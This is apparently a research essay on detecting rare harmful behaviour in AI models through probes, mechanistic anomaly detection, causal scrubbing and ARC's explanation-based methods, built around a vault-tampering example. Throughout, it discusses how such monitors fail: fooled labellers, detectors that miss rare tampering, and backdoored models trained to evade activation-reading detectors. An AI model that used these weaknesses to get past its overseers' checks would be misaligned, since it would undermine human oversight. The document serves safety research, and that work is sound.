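Suppose a behaviour occurs on one input in a million, and a probe catches 99% of cases with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A billion inputs from D contain about 1,000 cases, of which the probe catches 990. It also raises about a million false alarms on the remaining inputs, so only about one alarm in 1,010 is real. For a base rate p, a sensitivity s (the share of cases the probe catches) and a false alarm rate f, the general formula is

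Pr[behaviour | alarm] = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Checking every alarm for one minute would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. An alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of the behaviour from one in a million to about one in a thousand. But for half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

AUC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for inputs with the behaviour and one for inputs without it. A probe with an AUC of 0.99 catches 58% of cases at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 7% at a false alarm rate of one in a million. The probe in the example above would need an AUC of about 0.9999. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes, so researchers have to measure both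 error rates at the threshold they intend to use.

A large training set makes the false alarm rate easy to measure. If a probe raises no false alarms on three million held-out inputs without the behaviour, the rule of three shows, at 95% confidence, that its false alarm rate is at most one in a million. The miss rate is harder to measure. To show that the probe misses no more than 1% of cases, it would have to catch all of about 300 fresh cases. At a base rate of one in a million, someone would have to label about 300 million random inputs to find that many. Writing artificial cases takes much less work, but they don't come from the training distribution, so the measured miss rate may not apply to real cases. Published tests rarely use base rates anywhere near this low. Kantamneni and colleagues studied class imbalance, but even their rarest class made up 5% of the examples.

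One probe in the Gemini study raised false alarms on only 0.1% of ordinary coding requests, while missing about 10% of short attacks. Because real attacks are very rare, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

Checking the probe's alarms with a second detector can help a lot. If the second detector also had 99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about half of the alarms that passed both checks would be real. However, detectors tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. For instance, the chosen Gemini probe raised false alarms on 7% of innocent questions about computer security, and Gemini 2.5 Flash raised them on 14%. On inputs like these, the second check would remove far fewer false alarms than it would if the mistakes were independent.

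### When the people who label can be fooled

Everything so far assumes that the labels are right. Even with correct labels, a probe may learn something other than the intended property. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier probes that could tell true statements from false ones but failed on changes as simple as negation, possibly because they had picked up features that only correlated with truth in their training data. This does little harm on fresh samples from D, because the correlation still holds there. Wrong labels are more serious because they cause errors even on those samples.

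This labelling problem is central to ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An inspector labels each episode in the vault, and may mistake a skilful robber's fake diamond for the real one. For an episode x, let T(x) be 1 if there was tampering, and H(x) be 1 if the inspector believes there was. The owner wants a probe that predicts T, but the labels are values of H.

If the robber never fooled the inspector in N training episodes, T and H agree on all of them. A probe for T and a probe for H then fit the data equally well, and more episodes of this kind cannot separate them. By the rule of three, T and H differ on at most 3/N of the inputs from D, at 95% confidence, so for most purposes it wouldn't matter which probe the owner had. But the owner can't know that the robber never fooled the inspector, because episodes in which he did look the same in the records as episodes in which nothing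 happened.

Suppose instead that the inspector misses tampering once in 10,000 episodes. A million labelled episodes then contain about 100 wrong labels. A perfect probe for H matches every label, while a perfect probe for T contradicts those 100, so training favours the wrong probe. With ten million episodes, there are about 1,000 wrong labels and the effect is stronger. Held-out episodes don't expose the mistake because the same inspector labelled them. The probe for H has a measured error rate of zero, although it misses every robbery that would fool a person.

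More accurate labels would help in cases where adding more labels doesn't. An expert who thoroughly tested the diamond after each of 30,000 randomly chosen episodes would expect to find about three robberies that the inspector had missed. But this requires a test that robbers can't fool, and the problem is hardest when no such test exists.

The owner might also hope that the model represents T more simply than H, in which case a probe with few adjustable weights might learn T and ignore a small number of wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. The team trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. Overall, the classifiers were about equally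 accurate. But on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, a classifier built on a single sparse autoencoder feature did better than one built on 128 features, which did much better than logistic regression on the raw activations.

This is only one dataset, and the vote can be wrong. When native speakers checked the same dataset in an earlier study, they disagreed with only 13% of the labels. The researchers could compare the classifiers only because they had a second opinion they trusted more than the labels. The vault's owner has no such second opinion and can't tell from overall accuracy which probe to choose.

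### Detectors that learn only from trusted inputs

Another way to avoid labelling the bad behaviour is to learn what the model's activations look like on trusted inputs and flag anything unusual. The simplest such detector extends the widget factory's rule from one measurement to thousands. It computes the mean μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. A new input with activations a gets the score

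√( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ),

known as the Mahalanobis distance. If two activations normally rise together, an input on which one is high and the other low gets a high score, even if both values are within their usual ranges.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and other detectors on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and several other subjects. The detectors were trained only on Alice-like prompts, then tested on whether they scored Bob-like prompts higher than new Alice-like ones.

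Instead of activations, some of the detectors used attribution, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if the output of one of its parts were replaced with that part's average output. Attribution should reflect the mechanism more closely, since a part can be active without affecting the answer. For both activations and attributions, the team also tried the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is compared with its neighbours.

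| Data and scoring method | Average AUC, Mistral | Average AUC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Attribution did not consistently improve detection. EleutherAI, Johnston and Belrose's research group, found the same in related experiments on Mistral. Its best activation-based detector averaged 0.87, and its best detector based on attribution alone averaged 0.85. Attribution did notably better on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, but combining the two kinds of data did not significantly improve detection.

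Performance differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On each arithmetic task, the best detector reached an AUC of at least 0.97 for both models. On city populations, the average AUC over detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. On sentiment, detection was close to chance for both models. Testing a detector on one task would therefore give little idea of how it would perform on another.

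Detection worked even when the model gave the same answer for Bob as for Alice, which happens when Bob's rule is right. With Mistral's activations and the Mahalanobis distance, the AUC was 0.83 on questions where the two agree and 0.79 where they disagree. This is encouraging for the vault, where a real diamond and a hacked camera lead to the same predicted video.

However, the detectors may have responded to the name in the prompt rather than to how the model answered. In an earlier version of the experiment, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every unusual one Bob, and EleutherAI's detector reached an average AUC of 0.95. When the researchers added more names, detection became harder on most tasks and much harder on some. A good score on such a test can therefore come from detecting an unusual input rather than an unusual mechanism.

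Both sets of experiments also include a distribution shift. The trusted prompts contain easy questions and four of the Alice-like names, while the test prompts contain hard questions and the other twelve names of each kind. EleutherAI did this deliberately to test how the shift affects detectors. On the population task, its plots show that the activations for normal test prompts are separate from those for trusted prompts, so a detector could mistake a hard question for an anomaly. A set of science questions had an extreme shift by accident, with "true" the correct answer to over 99% of the easy questions and "false" the correct answer to over 99% of the hard ones.

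These scores are therefore probably lower than the same detectors would achieve without a shift, by an unknown amount. A direct test would draw the trusted prompts and the normal test prompts from the same mixture of names and difficulties. EleutherAI set aside easy prompts with four Alice-like and four Bob-like names, which could support a similar test, but its averages are for the hard questions. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about real anomalies, because all the anomalies here follow one artificial rule and have a fairly obvious cue, while a rare failure in a real model might be much subtler.

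Johnston and colleagues obtained higher scores, 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, by giving a detector the whole batch of test prompts before flagging any of them. The detector looks for directions in which the new activations vary more than the trusted ones. The method works when a batch contains many similar anomalies, as theirs did. If tampering happens once in a million episodes, a batch of a thousand will almost always contain none, and even a much larger batch may have too few to stand out.

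*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, takes a different approach, partly because attackers can disguise a model's activations. Its method repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and records how the model's error on each input changes. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together. The method flags a new input when its error does not move with that of any input in a small trusted set.

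The main test uses image classifiers with backdoors, in which an attacker has trained the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a small trigger. Across seven attacks and four datasets, the method had an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next-best method. The rating rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on clean images. In its usual form it runs from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The paper also reports near-perfect detection of several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models trained to evade detectors that read activations.

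A backdoor test is closer to the no-shift case than the Alice and Bob experiments are if its clean test images come from the same source as the trusted ones. The trusted set then lacks only the trigger, just as the owner's samples may contain no tampering when tampering is very rare under D. But a benchmark needs many images with triggers to measure how well a detector works, so the owner can't use its rating to work out how many false alarms to expect for each correct alarm when triggers appear once in a million inputs.

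## Does an explanation that fits the training distribution show what the model computes?

A detector can score well without tracking how the model produces its answers. With an explanation of that process, a researcher could check whether a new input fits it. Researchers test such explanations on samples from D, and, as with a probe, the score on held-out samples carries over to later inputs. But an explanation can score well and still leave out a rare mechanism or describe a mechanism the model doesn't use.

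### Testing an explanation by replacing activations

A typical explanation is a claim that certain parts of a model produce a behaviour and that the other parts don't matter. The simplest test is ablation, in which a researcher overwrites the activations of a supposedly irrelevant part and checks whether the model performs as well as before. The AI safety group Redwood Research, in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), compares three versions:

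- Zero ablation sets the activations to zero.
- Mean ablation sets each activation to its average over the data.
- Resampling ablation substitutes the activations that the part has on another, randomly chosen input.

Redwood Research prefers resampling because the claim being tested is usually that a part carries no relevant information about the current input. Suppose a part outputs 5 on every input and a later layer subtracts 5. The part carries no information, but setting it to zero gives the later layer a value it never receives on D, which could ruin the prediction. Mean ablation has a similar problem if a part always outputs either 1 or −1, since it replaces the output with the average, 0, which never occurs. Resampling avoids this by using only activations that the part produces.

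Causal scrubbing applies resampling to a whole explanation at once. Take a model that reads three numbers and predicts a yes-or-no label. A researcher proposes that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part E combines the checks with an "or". Another part, C, and the third number supposedly don't matter. The test then works backwards from the output:

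1. Draw an input from the data, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its label.
2. Pick a random input for which the "or" has the same value, such as (8, 0, 4). If the explanation is right, E's activation on this input should serve equally well.
3. Build E's activation from further random inputs. A's activation comes from an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, and B's from one that agrees on the second number. C's can come from any input.
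4. Replace whatever A and B supposedly ignore in the same way. For A, this means the second and third numbers.
5. Compute the model's output from these activations and measure its loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, against the label from step 1.
6. Repeat for many inputs and average the losses.

Redwood Research converts the average into a score:

score = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

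Here L_model is the model's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss with the replacements, and L_random is its loss when the labels are shuffled. A score of 100% means the replacements did not raise the model's average loss.

The group tried this on a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the explanation, two of the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. The explanation scored 88% when it included details of how the first two heads work, 84% when it included details of the third instead, and 72% when it included both.

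Adding detail to an explanation lowers its score because a more specific explanation allows more replacements, and each can expose a mistake. An explanation in which everything matters allows no replacements, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the explanation is.

Redwood Research also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. A simple explanation scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the group allowed information to travel through more parts of the model. A few months later, a member of the project commented that they no longer knew how to interpret such scores. They would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but thought lower scores could mean anything from "good enough" to "basically useless".

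### What an average score can hide

If a model gives the correct answer a probability q, its loss is usually −ln q nats. Each additional nat means the probability was lower by a factor of e, about 2.718. Ten more nats means it was lower by a factor of about 22,000, such as 0.004% instead of 90%.

Suppose an explanation leaves out a part that matters on one input in 100,000, and that replacing this part's activation raises the loss on that input by 10 nats. The average loss rises by only 10/100,000 = 0.0001 nats. If L_random is 1 nat above L_model, the score falls by 0.01 percentage points. The parentheses explanations fell short of 100% by at least 12 points, so nobody would notice. A very large sample would make the average more precise, but the average still wouldn't show which inputs were responsible.

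Examining the inputs one at a time would be better. A billion samples contain about 10,000 on which the omitted part matters, and a 10-nat change would be easy to notice if the explanation were nearly perfect on the other inputs. If the explanation were less accurate, these inputs could be hard to distinguish from many others with large changes. If the mechanism is so rare that it was never active in the sample, replacing activations on that sample can't reveal it.

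Errors in an explanation can also cancel in the average. Redwood Research describes models that use a rule of thumb and have other parts that suppress it when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, those parts only hurt performance. An explanation that ignores them overestimates how much the rule contributes, which can hide the fact that the explanation also leaves out a helpful part. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the explanation to see which ones change the score most. This could expose errors that cancel, but if the data contains no examples of a mechanism, the adversary would have to find it in the weights.

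Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. In the vault, "the diamond is there" and "the cameras show a diamond" agree in every episode without successful tampering. An explanation that confuses the two permits the same replacements as one that distinguishes them, so it gets the same score. As with probes, more samples help only if somebody recognises the tampering in them.

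### Several explanations can fit equally well

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation, using networks small enough to search very thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for every circuit, or sub-network, that still computes XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then searched for ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

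They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could implement them. A place counted as a match only if swapping its activations between inputs changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced this number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

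Some of this variety may result from lenient tests. A circuit that computes XOR on its own is sufficient for the behaviour, but the full network may not rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would also require researchers to justify leaving out the rest of the network. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They acknowledge that the result may not extend to large language models.

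If two explanations give the same outputs on every input from D, either will do for predicting those outputs. The choice can still matter for mechanistic anomaly detection, because a new input may use a new mechanism under one explanation but not the other. For example, XOR can be described as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Suppose the trusted samples include every combination except A false and B true. Under the first description, this new input gives the intermediate gates the same values as A true and B false, so nothing is unusual. Under the second, it activates a gate that was inactive on every trusted sample, so a detector should flag it.

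### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs and fail on others. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the activations that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to, keeping only a few directions.

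The simplified model, with as few as four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Friedman and colleagues also forced the model to attend to a single earlier bracket. This version matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. Models trained on Java code showed similar gaps when tested on other programming languages.

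Deeper nesting and new programming languages are distribution shifts, so those failures don't count against an explanation in the no-shift setting. New bracket patterns, however, also occur in fresh samples from D. Friedman and colleagues obtained them by sampling more strings and keeping those whose patterns were missing from the 200,000 training strings. Fresh samples would probably include many such strings, since the strings with familiar patterns were all short. A test on unfiltered held-out samples would therefore have caught some of the simplified model's errors, which a test restricted to familiar patterns can miss even though D hasn't changed.

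### Charging an explanation for its length

ARC wants a standard that rewards explanations for more than a good fit. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes one:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term measures how much the explanation had to assume or point out, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. ARC measures both in bits. An event with probability q has a surprise of log₂(1/q) bits, so a fair coin flip has a surprise of one bit. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

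ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of those inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
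| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, or 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), about 0.415 bits per input. The remaining patterns show that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE and so is their OR.

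Someone who had tried only 100 of the inputs could notice the same patterns and deduce the other 156 outputs. This makes explanations attractive for rare behaviours, since samples alone don't guarantee what the outputs on untried inputs will be.

Adding up surprise over all inputs also makes rare mechanisms harder to ignore. In the earlier example, leaving out the part adds 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, of surprise on each of about 10,000 inputs in a billion samples. That is 144,000 bits, so including the part would lower the total even if describing it took 1,000 bits. But leaving out a mechanism that was inactive in every sample adds nothing to the sum, so the sum gives no reason to look for it.

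The totals also depend on what the researcher considered possible beforehand. Counting the OR gate as a single bit means assuming that it was equally likely to be an AND gate and couldn't have been anything else.

ARC accepts heuristic explanations, in which it assumes that the parts of a network don't interact in any special way until someone points out that they do. Similarly, it is sensible to estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros if no pattern is known, even though nobody has proved it. ARC doesn't require proofs because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between the parts, and ARC expects the resulting guarantees to be too weak for large models. However, a rare harmful mechanism may be the sort of structure that nobody has pointed out. ARC hopes to reduce this risk by searching thoroughly for structure.

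### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo* (2026) is a set of small trained models that ARC released as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand networks completely. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and belong to four families, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on models that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

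For these models, an explanation has to yield an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from its weights. ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model, a measure of how much training narrowed down the possible weights. It also uses an easier standard, under which the estimate must be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of compute.

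| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Model's accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" full understanding; roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial understanding; no estimate that competes with sampling |

The 10-parameter model only has to find the smaller of two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, and in each one the model computes a simple weighted difference. The answer is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, the weights on the two numbers are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the model errs only when the numbers are almost the same. This predicts one error in about 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the optimisation involved.

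Checking regions one by one doesn't work for deeper models, because the number of regions grows exponentially. ARC instead tried to identify what each of the 16 hidden neurons in the 432-parameter model computes. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. ARC found similar descriptions for four others, but most of the remaining 11 have many strong connections and are harder to separate. ARC used what it learned to build a 99% accurate model by hand, but couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to those in the handmade one.

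ARC says that for most of the larger AlgZoo models, even an estimate as good as sampling would be a major breakthrough. Large language models have billions of parameters and can easily do the same tasks, so a full understanding of them seems a long way off.

### Whether a partial explanation is enough

Detection may not require full understanding. ARC notes that partial success could be useful for practical purposes such as low probability estimation. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing, wrote in a later review of the project that faithful explanations of models beyond toy size are probably infeasible. He argued that researchers should judge methods by how well they do useful tasks, such as detecting tampering with measurements. An explanation with a score of 72% might pass such a test if it covers the right mechanism.

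The mechanism researchers need to understand depends on the detector. If they understand how the model represents a hacked camera, they can look for that computation on each new input and ignore the rest of the model. But they have to find it first, possibly without any examples of a hacked camera. Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids that step, but it needs a nearly complete explanation of how the model normally predicts a diamond. If the explanation fails on even 0.1% of ordinary inputs and tampering is much rarer than that, almost every alarm will be false.

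The explanation must also be specific enough to exclude tampering. "The model predicts a diamond because it expects the cameras to show one" is true of every diamond prediction, including those caused by a hacked camera. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding sufficiently specific explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan, because there is no simple reason to expect the search to be tractable.

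## How could one tell that a fresh sample got its output by an unusual mechanism?

An explanation of how a model usually predicts a diamond helps with detection only if we can check whether it also accounts for the prediction on a new input. In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano proposed a way to check this. His proposal relies on a notion of explanation that ARC hasn't yet defined precisely, but the proposal is specific enough to work through with numbers.

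### Unusual mechanisms and unusual inputs

In Christiano's formal version, introduced earlier, f(x) could be how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. If E[f] is the average of f over D, the question is how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons f varies on D, and how much comes from something new.

Detecting an unusual mechanism differs from detecting an unusual input, as a made-up function shows. Let f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 2t(x), where x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The trigger t(x) is 1 on one input in a million and 0 on the rest. The average of f is almost exactly 0, and x₁ and x₂ account for 99.9998% of its variance.

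| New input | f(x*) | Part due to x₁ and x₂ | Part due to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 6, x₂ = 5, no trigger | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1.2, x₂ = 0.8, no trigger | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = −0.1, trigger | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The input with x₁ = 6 and its output are both extremely rare, but the function handles the input in the usual way. The input with the trigger has the same output as an ordinary input, but for a completely different reason. A search for strange inputs might miss the second input, because nearly every input with thousands of features is strange in some respect. One therefore has to check whether the output depends on the strange feature.

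Nobody has a formula that lists the reasons for a real network's output, but the same contrast can arise. One of Christiano's suggested test problems uses a program that turns 10,000 bits into an image of randomly placed shapes, and a network that detects a square near the centre. The detector usually fires because the program drew a square there, but occasionally it fires because four separate lines happened to form one. The task is to distinguish these cases using the activations of the program and the detector together.

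In the vault example, Christiano supposes that the diamond normally appears on camera for roughly this reason: the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. This explanation no longer applies if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, even if the fake matches it atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here the robber made a huge disturbance designed to leave everything looking the same. Christiano thinks that if the diamond keeps appearing for the normal reason, it is plausible that nobody has stolen it.

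### Why the whole explanation covers too much

A test that finds an explanation for the diamond predictions on D and checks whether it also covers the prediction on x* can miss a hacked camera. Tampering may have some small probability under D, so a complete explanation of how often the model predicts a diamond would include hacked cameras as one of the reasons, with a tiny weight. That explanation would therefore also cover the prediction when x* contains a hacked camera.

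The owner can't just delete the part of the explanation about hacked cameras, because the explanation describes weights and activations and may contain thousands of reasons that nobody can read. The owner may know only that the bad reasons, taken together, are rare.

### The algorithm

Christiano's proposal uses only that knowledge. In the simplest case, the model has N separate reasons for predicting a diamond, and each prediction is due to exactly one of them. Let pₖ be the share of diamond predictions on D that are due to reason k, so that the shares add up to 1. The steps are:

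1. Explain why the model often predicts a diamond on D, and find the share of each reason.
2. Choose a small number ε (epsilon) that is larger than the total share of all the bad reasons.
3. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if its shares add up to at least 1 − ε.
4. On a new input x* for which the model predicts a diamond, work out how much of the prediction each plausibly good set explains, and take the smallest answer.
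5. Flag x* if some plausibly good set fails to explain the prediction.

The bad reasons add up to less than ε, so the set of all good reasons must be one of the plausibly good sets. If every plausibly good set explains the prediction on x*, then the good reasons explain it too, so the owner doesn't need to find out which reasons are good.

Suppose there are four reasons, and ε is 0.001. The owner doesn't know the descriptions in the table.

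| Reason for the predicted diamond | Share | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | Result on such an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.60 | No | Pass |
| The robber gives up at the door | 0.30 | No | Pass |
| A guard stops the robber | 0.0995 | No | Pass |
| The robber hacks the cameras | 0.0005 | Yes | Flag |

A plausibly good set can omit reasons that contribute at most 0.001 in total, and only the last reason is small enough to omit. The detector therefore flags one diamond prediction in 2,000, with no false alarms.

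The result depends on the choice of ε. If the owner underestimates how often tampering occurs and sets ε at 0.0001, no set can omit the hacked cameras, so the detector never flags them. If the owner cautiously sets ε at 0.1, a set can also omit the guard. The detector then flags 10% of diamond predictions, and only one in 200 of those involves tampering.

More generally, when each prediction has a single reason, the detector flags exactly those inputs whose reason has a share of ε or less. It catches all the tampering if ε is large enough, but raises a false alarm whenever a good reason is also that rare.

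A prediction can also depend on several reasons at once, so ε has to exceed the total share of the bad reasons, not just the largest one. Suppose a hacked camera and a fake diamond each explain half of a prediction. If ε is large enough to omit only one of them, every plausibly good set still explains at least half of the prediction, and the input may pass.

Christiano says that careful preparation of the training set could justify a small ε. With fresh samples, the owner can use the rule of three to set it. If a reliable inspector examines 3,000 random episodes with a predicted diamond and finds no tampering, the owner can set ε at 0.001 with 95% confidence. The inspector doesn't have to be available when x* arrives. But if robbers could fool the inspector, ε would be too small, and the detector would let through the robberies that also fool people.

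Since x* comes from D, the chance that its predicted diamond has a bad reason is already below ε without examining the model's internals, so the detector is useful only if that chance is still too high.

### When good reasons are as rare as bad ones

Suppose 10,000 reasons are equally common, with a share of 0.0001 each, and ε is still 0.001. A plausibly good set can now omit any ten of them. Whatever the reason for the prediction on x*, some set omits it, so the detector flags every input and its alarms are uninformative. The detector goes from flagging nothing to flagging everything when the number of equally common reasons rises from 999 to 1,000.

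In Christiano's earlier missing-mass example, ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally important types of object permanence. Suppose the diamond appears safe because of type 79927168. The algorithm can't distinguish this type from sensor tampering, because a plausibly good set could leave out either.

His view that such false alarms are manageable seems right if rare good reasons together account for a small share of the model's predictions. If that share is 1% of diamond predictions, an inspector has to review only those. Even then, if tampering occurs once in a million diamond predictions, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each real case of tampering. Nobody knows how the reasons inside a large network are distributed, so the share might be much higher than 1%.

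A model whose rare heuristics overlap would cause fewer false alarms than one in which each rare prediction depends on only one heuristic. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 equal reasons contribute equally to one prediction. A plausibly good set of reasons can omit only ten in total, so it still explains at least 90% of that prediction.

One of the two remedies Christiano suggests for the case of a billion reasons is to make ε smaller. In the example with 10,000 reasons, if ε is lowered to 0.00005, no set can omit a reason with a share of 0.0001, so the false alarms stop. The detector still catches tampering, provided that tampering is rarer than 0.00005. To support that condition by inspection, the owner would need about 60,000 clean episodes instead of 3,000. For a billion equal reasons, the owner would need more than three billion.

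His other remedy is to ask the AI for a range of plans that keep the diamond safe for roughly the same mix of reasons as on D. This is presumably meant to limit tampering to at most ε of the plans, whereas an AI that searches freely might settle on the same rare reason every time. Fresh samples from D already have the normal mix, so this remedy adds nothing when there is no distribution shift.

A smaller ε can't prevent the false alarms described earlier, because under distribution shift a foiled robbery and a hacked camera may both have a share of zero. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that he would expect such alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He says others at ARC expected them only for more outlandish events.

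Christiano's tentative answer to the shift problem could help on D too. It uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond stays in place, that one fact causes both normal readings, whereas a robber has to fake each reading separately. The algorithm would look for where the causes of the two readings meet. If the billion kinds of object permanence all feed into one internal representation of the diamond, the causes would meet there in every case, and a detector might not need to distinguish between the kinds. If each kind has a separate path to the predictions, the second sensor wouldn't help. Christiano had put this idea aside until ARC had a clearer notion of explanation.

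### What may count as a separate reason?

The examples so far assume that someone has divided the explanation into reasons, but a bad division can ruin the method. Suppose "everything that happens on inputs other than x*" counts as a set of reasons. This set explains nearly all of the behaviour on D, since it omits only one very improbable input, but it doesn't explain x*. If such sets are allowed for every input, the detector will flag every input.

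Christiano therefore wants choosing a set of reasons to be like picking terms from a sum, rather than like training a classifier that can sort individual cases into good and bad arbitrarily. For the function f above, the terms are x₁, x₂ and the trigger, and nobody can split x₁ into separate reasons for different inputs. A neural network has no such obvious terms. As the earlier XOR example showed, two correct descriptions of one function can also differ on whether an input uses anything new. Christiano suggests that the detector could consider every explanation that fits D, if that doesn't cause too many false alarms.

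Charlie Steiner, a commenter on ARC's post, saw a risk of infinite regress. If a second AI has to judge whether the first one reasons in its usual way, a third might have to judge the second. Christiano answered that the method involves a search rather than a second AI that gives opinions. It looks for an explanation that fits D, then for part of that explanation that still fits D but not x*. He describes both searches as problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found.

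The detector's alarms are easier to verify than its decisions to let a sample through. When the search finds a plausibly good set that fails to explain x*, anyone can check that set and confirm that the alarm follows from the rule. If the detector lets x* through because the search found no such set, there may be no quick way to confirm that none exists, so a weak search would miss tampering without anyone noticing.

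### One explanation for a real diamond and a stolen one

Ramana Kumar objected in the comments that an explanation of the model's computation might not match what people mean by a diamond staying in the vault. The explanation might describe circuits that do something resembling object permanence on the training distribution. On a new input, the same circuits might predict a diamond although someone has stolen it. The explanation would still hold, so the detector would not flag the input, even though the normal reason in the outside world no longer applied. Kumar was thinking of inputs from outside the training distribution, but the problem could also arise on a very rare input from D.

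Christiano replied that an explanation can harmlessly cover both D and the new input x*, as long as another explanation covers D but not x*. The detector searches for the plausibly good set that explains x* *least* well, so one narrow explanation is enough to flag x*. He was willing to assume that the model's concepts are as strange as possible, but he couldn't find a concrete case in which every explanation of the behaviour on D also covered a theft. He tentatively thought that no such case exists.

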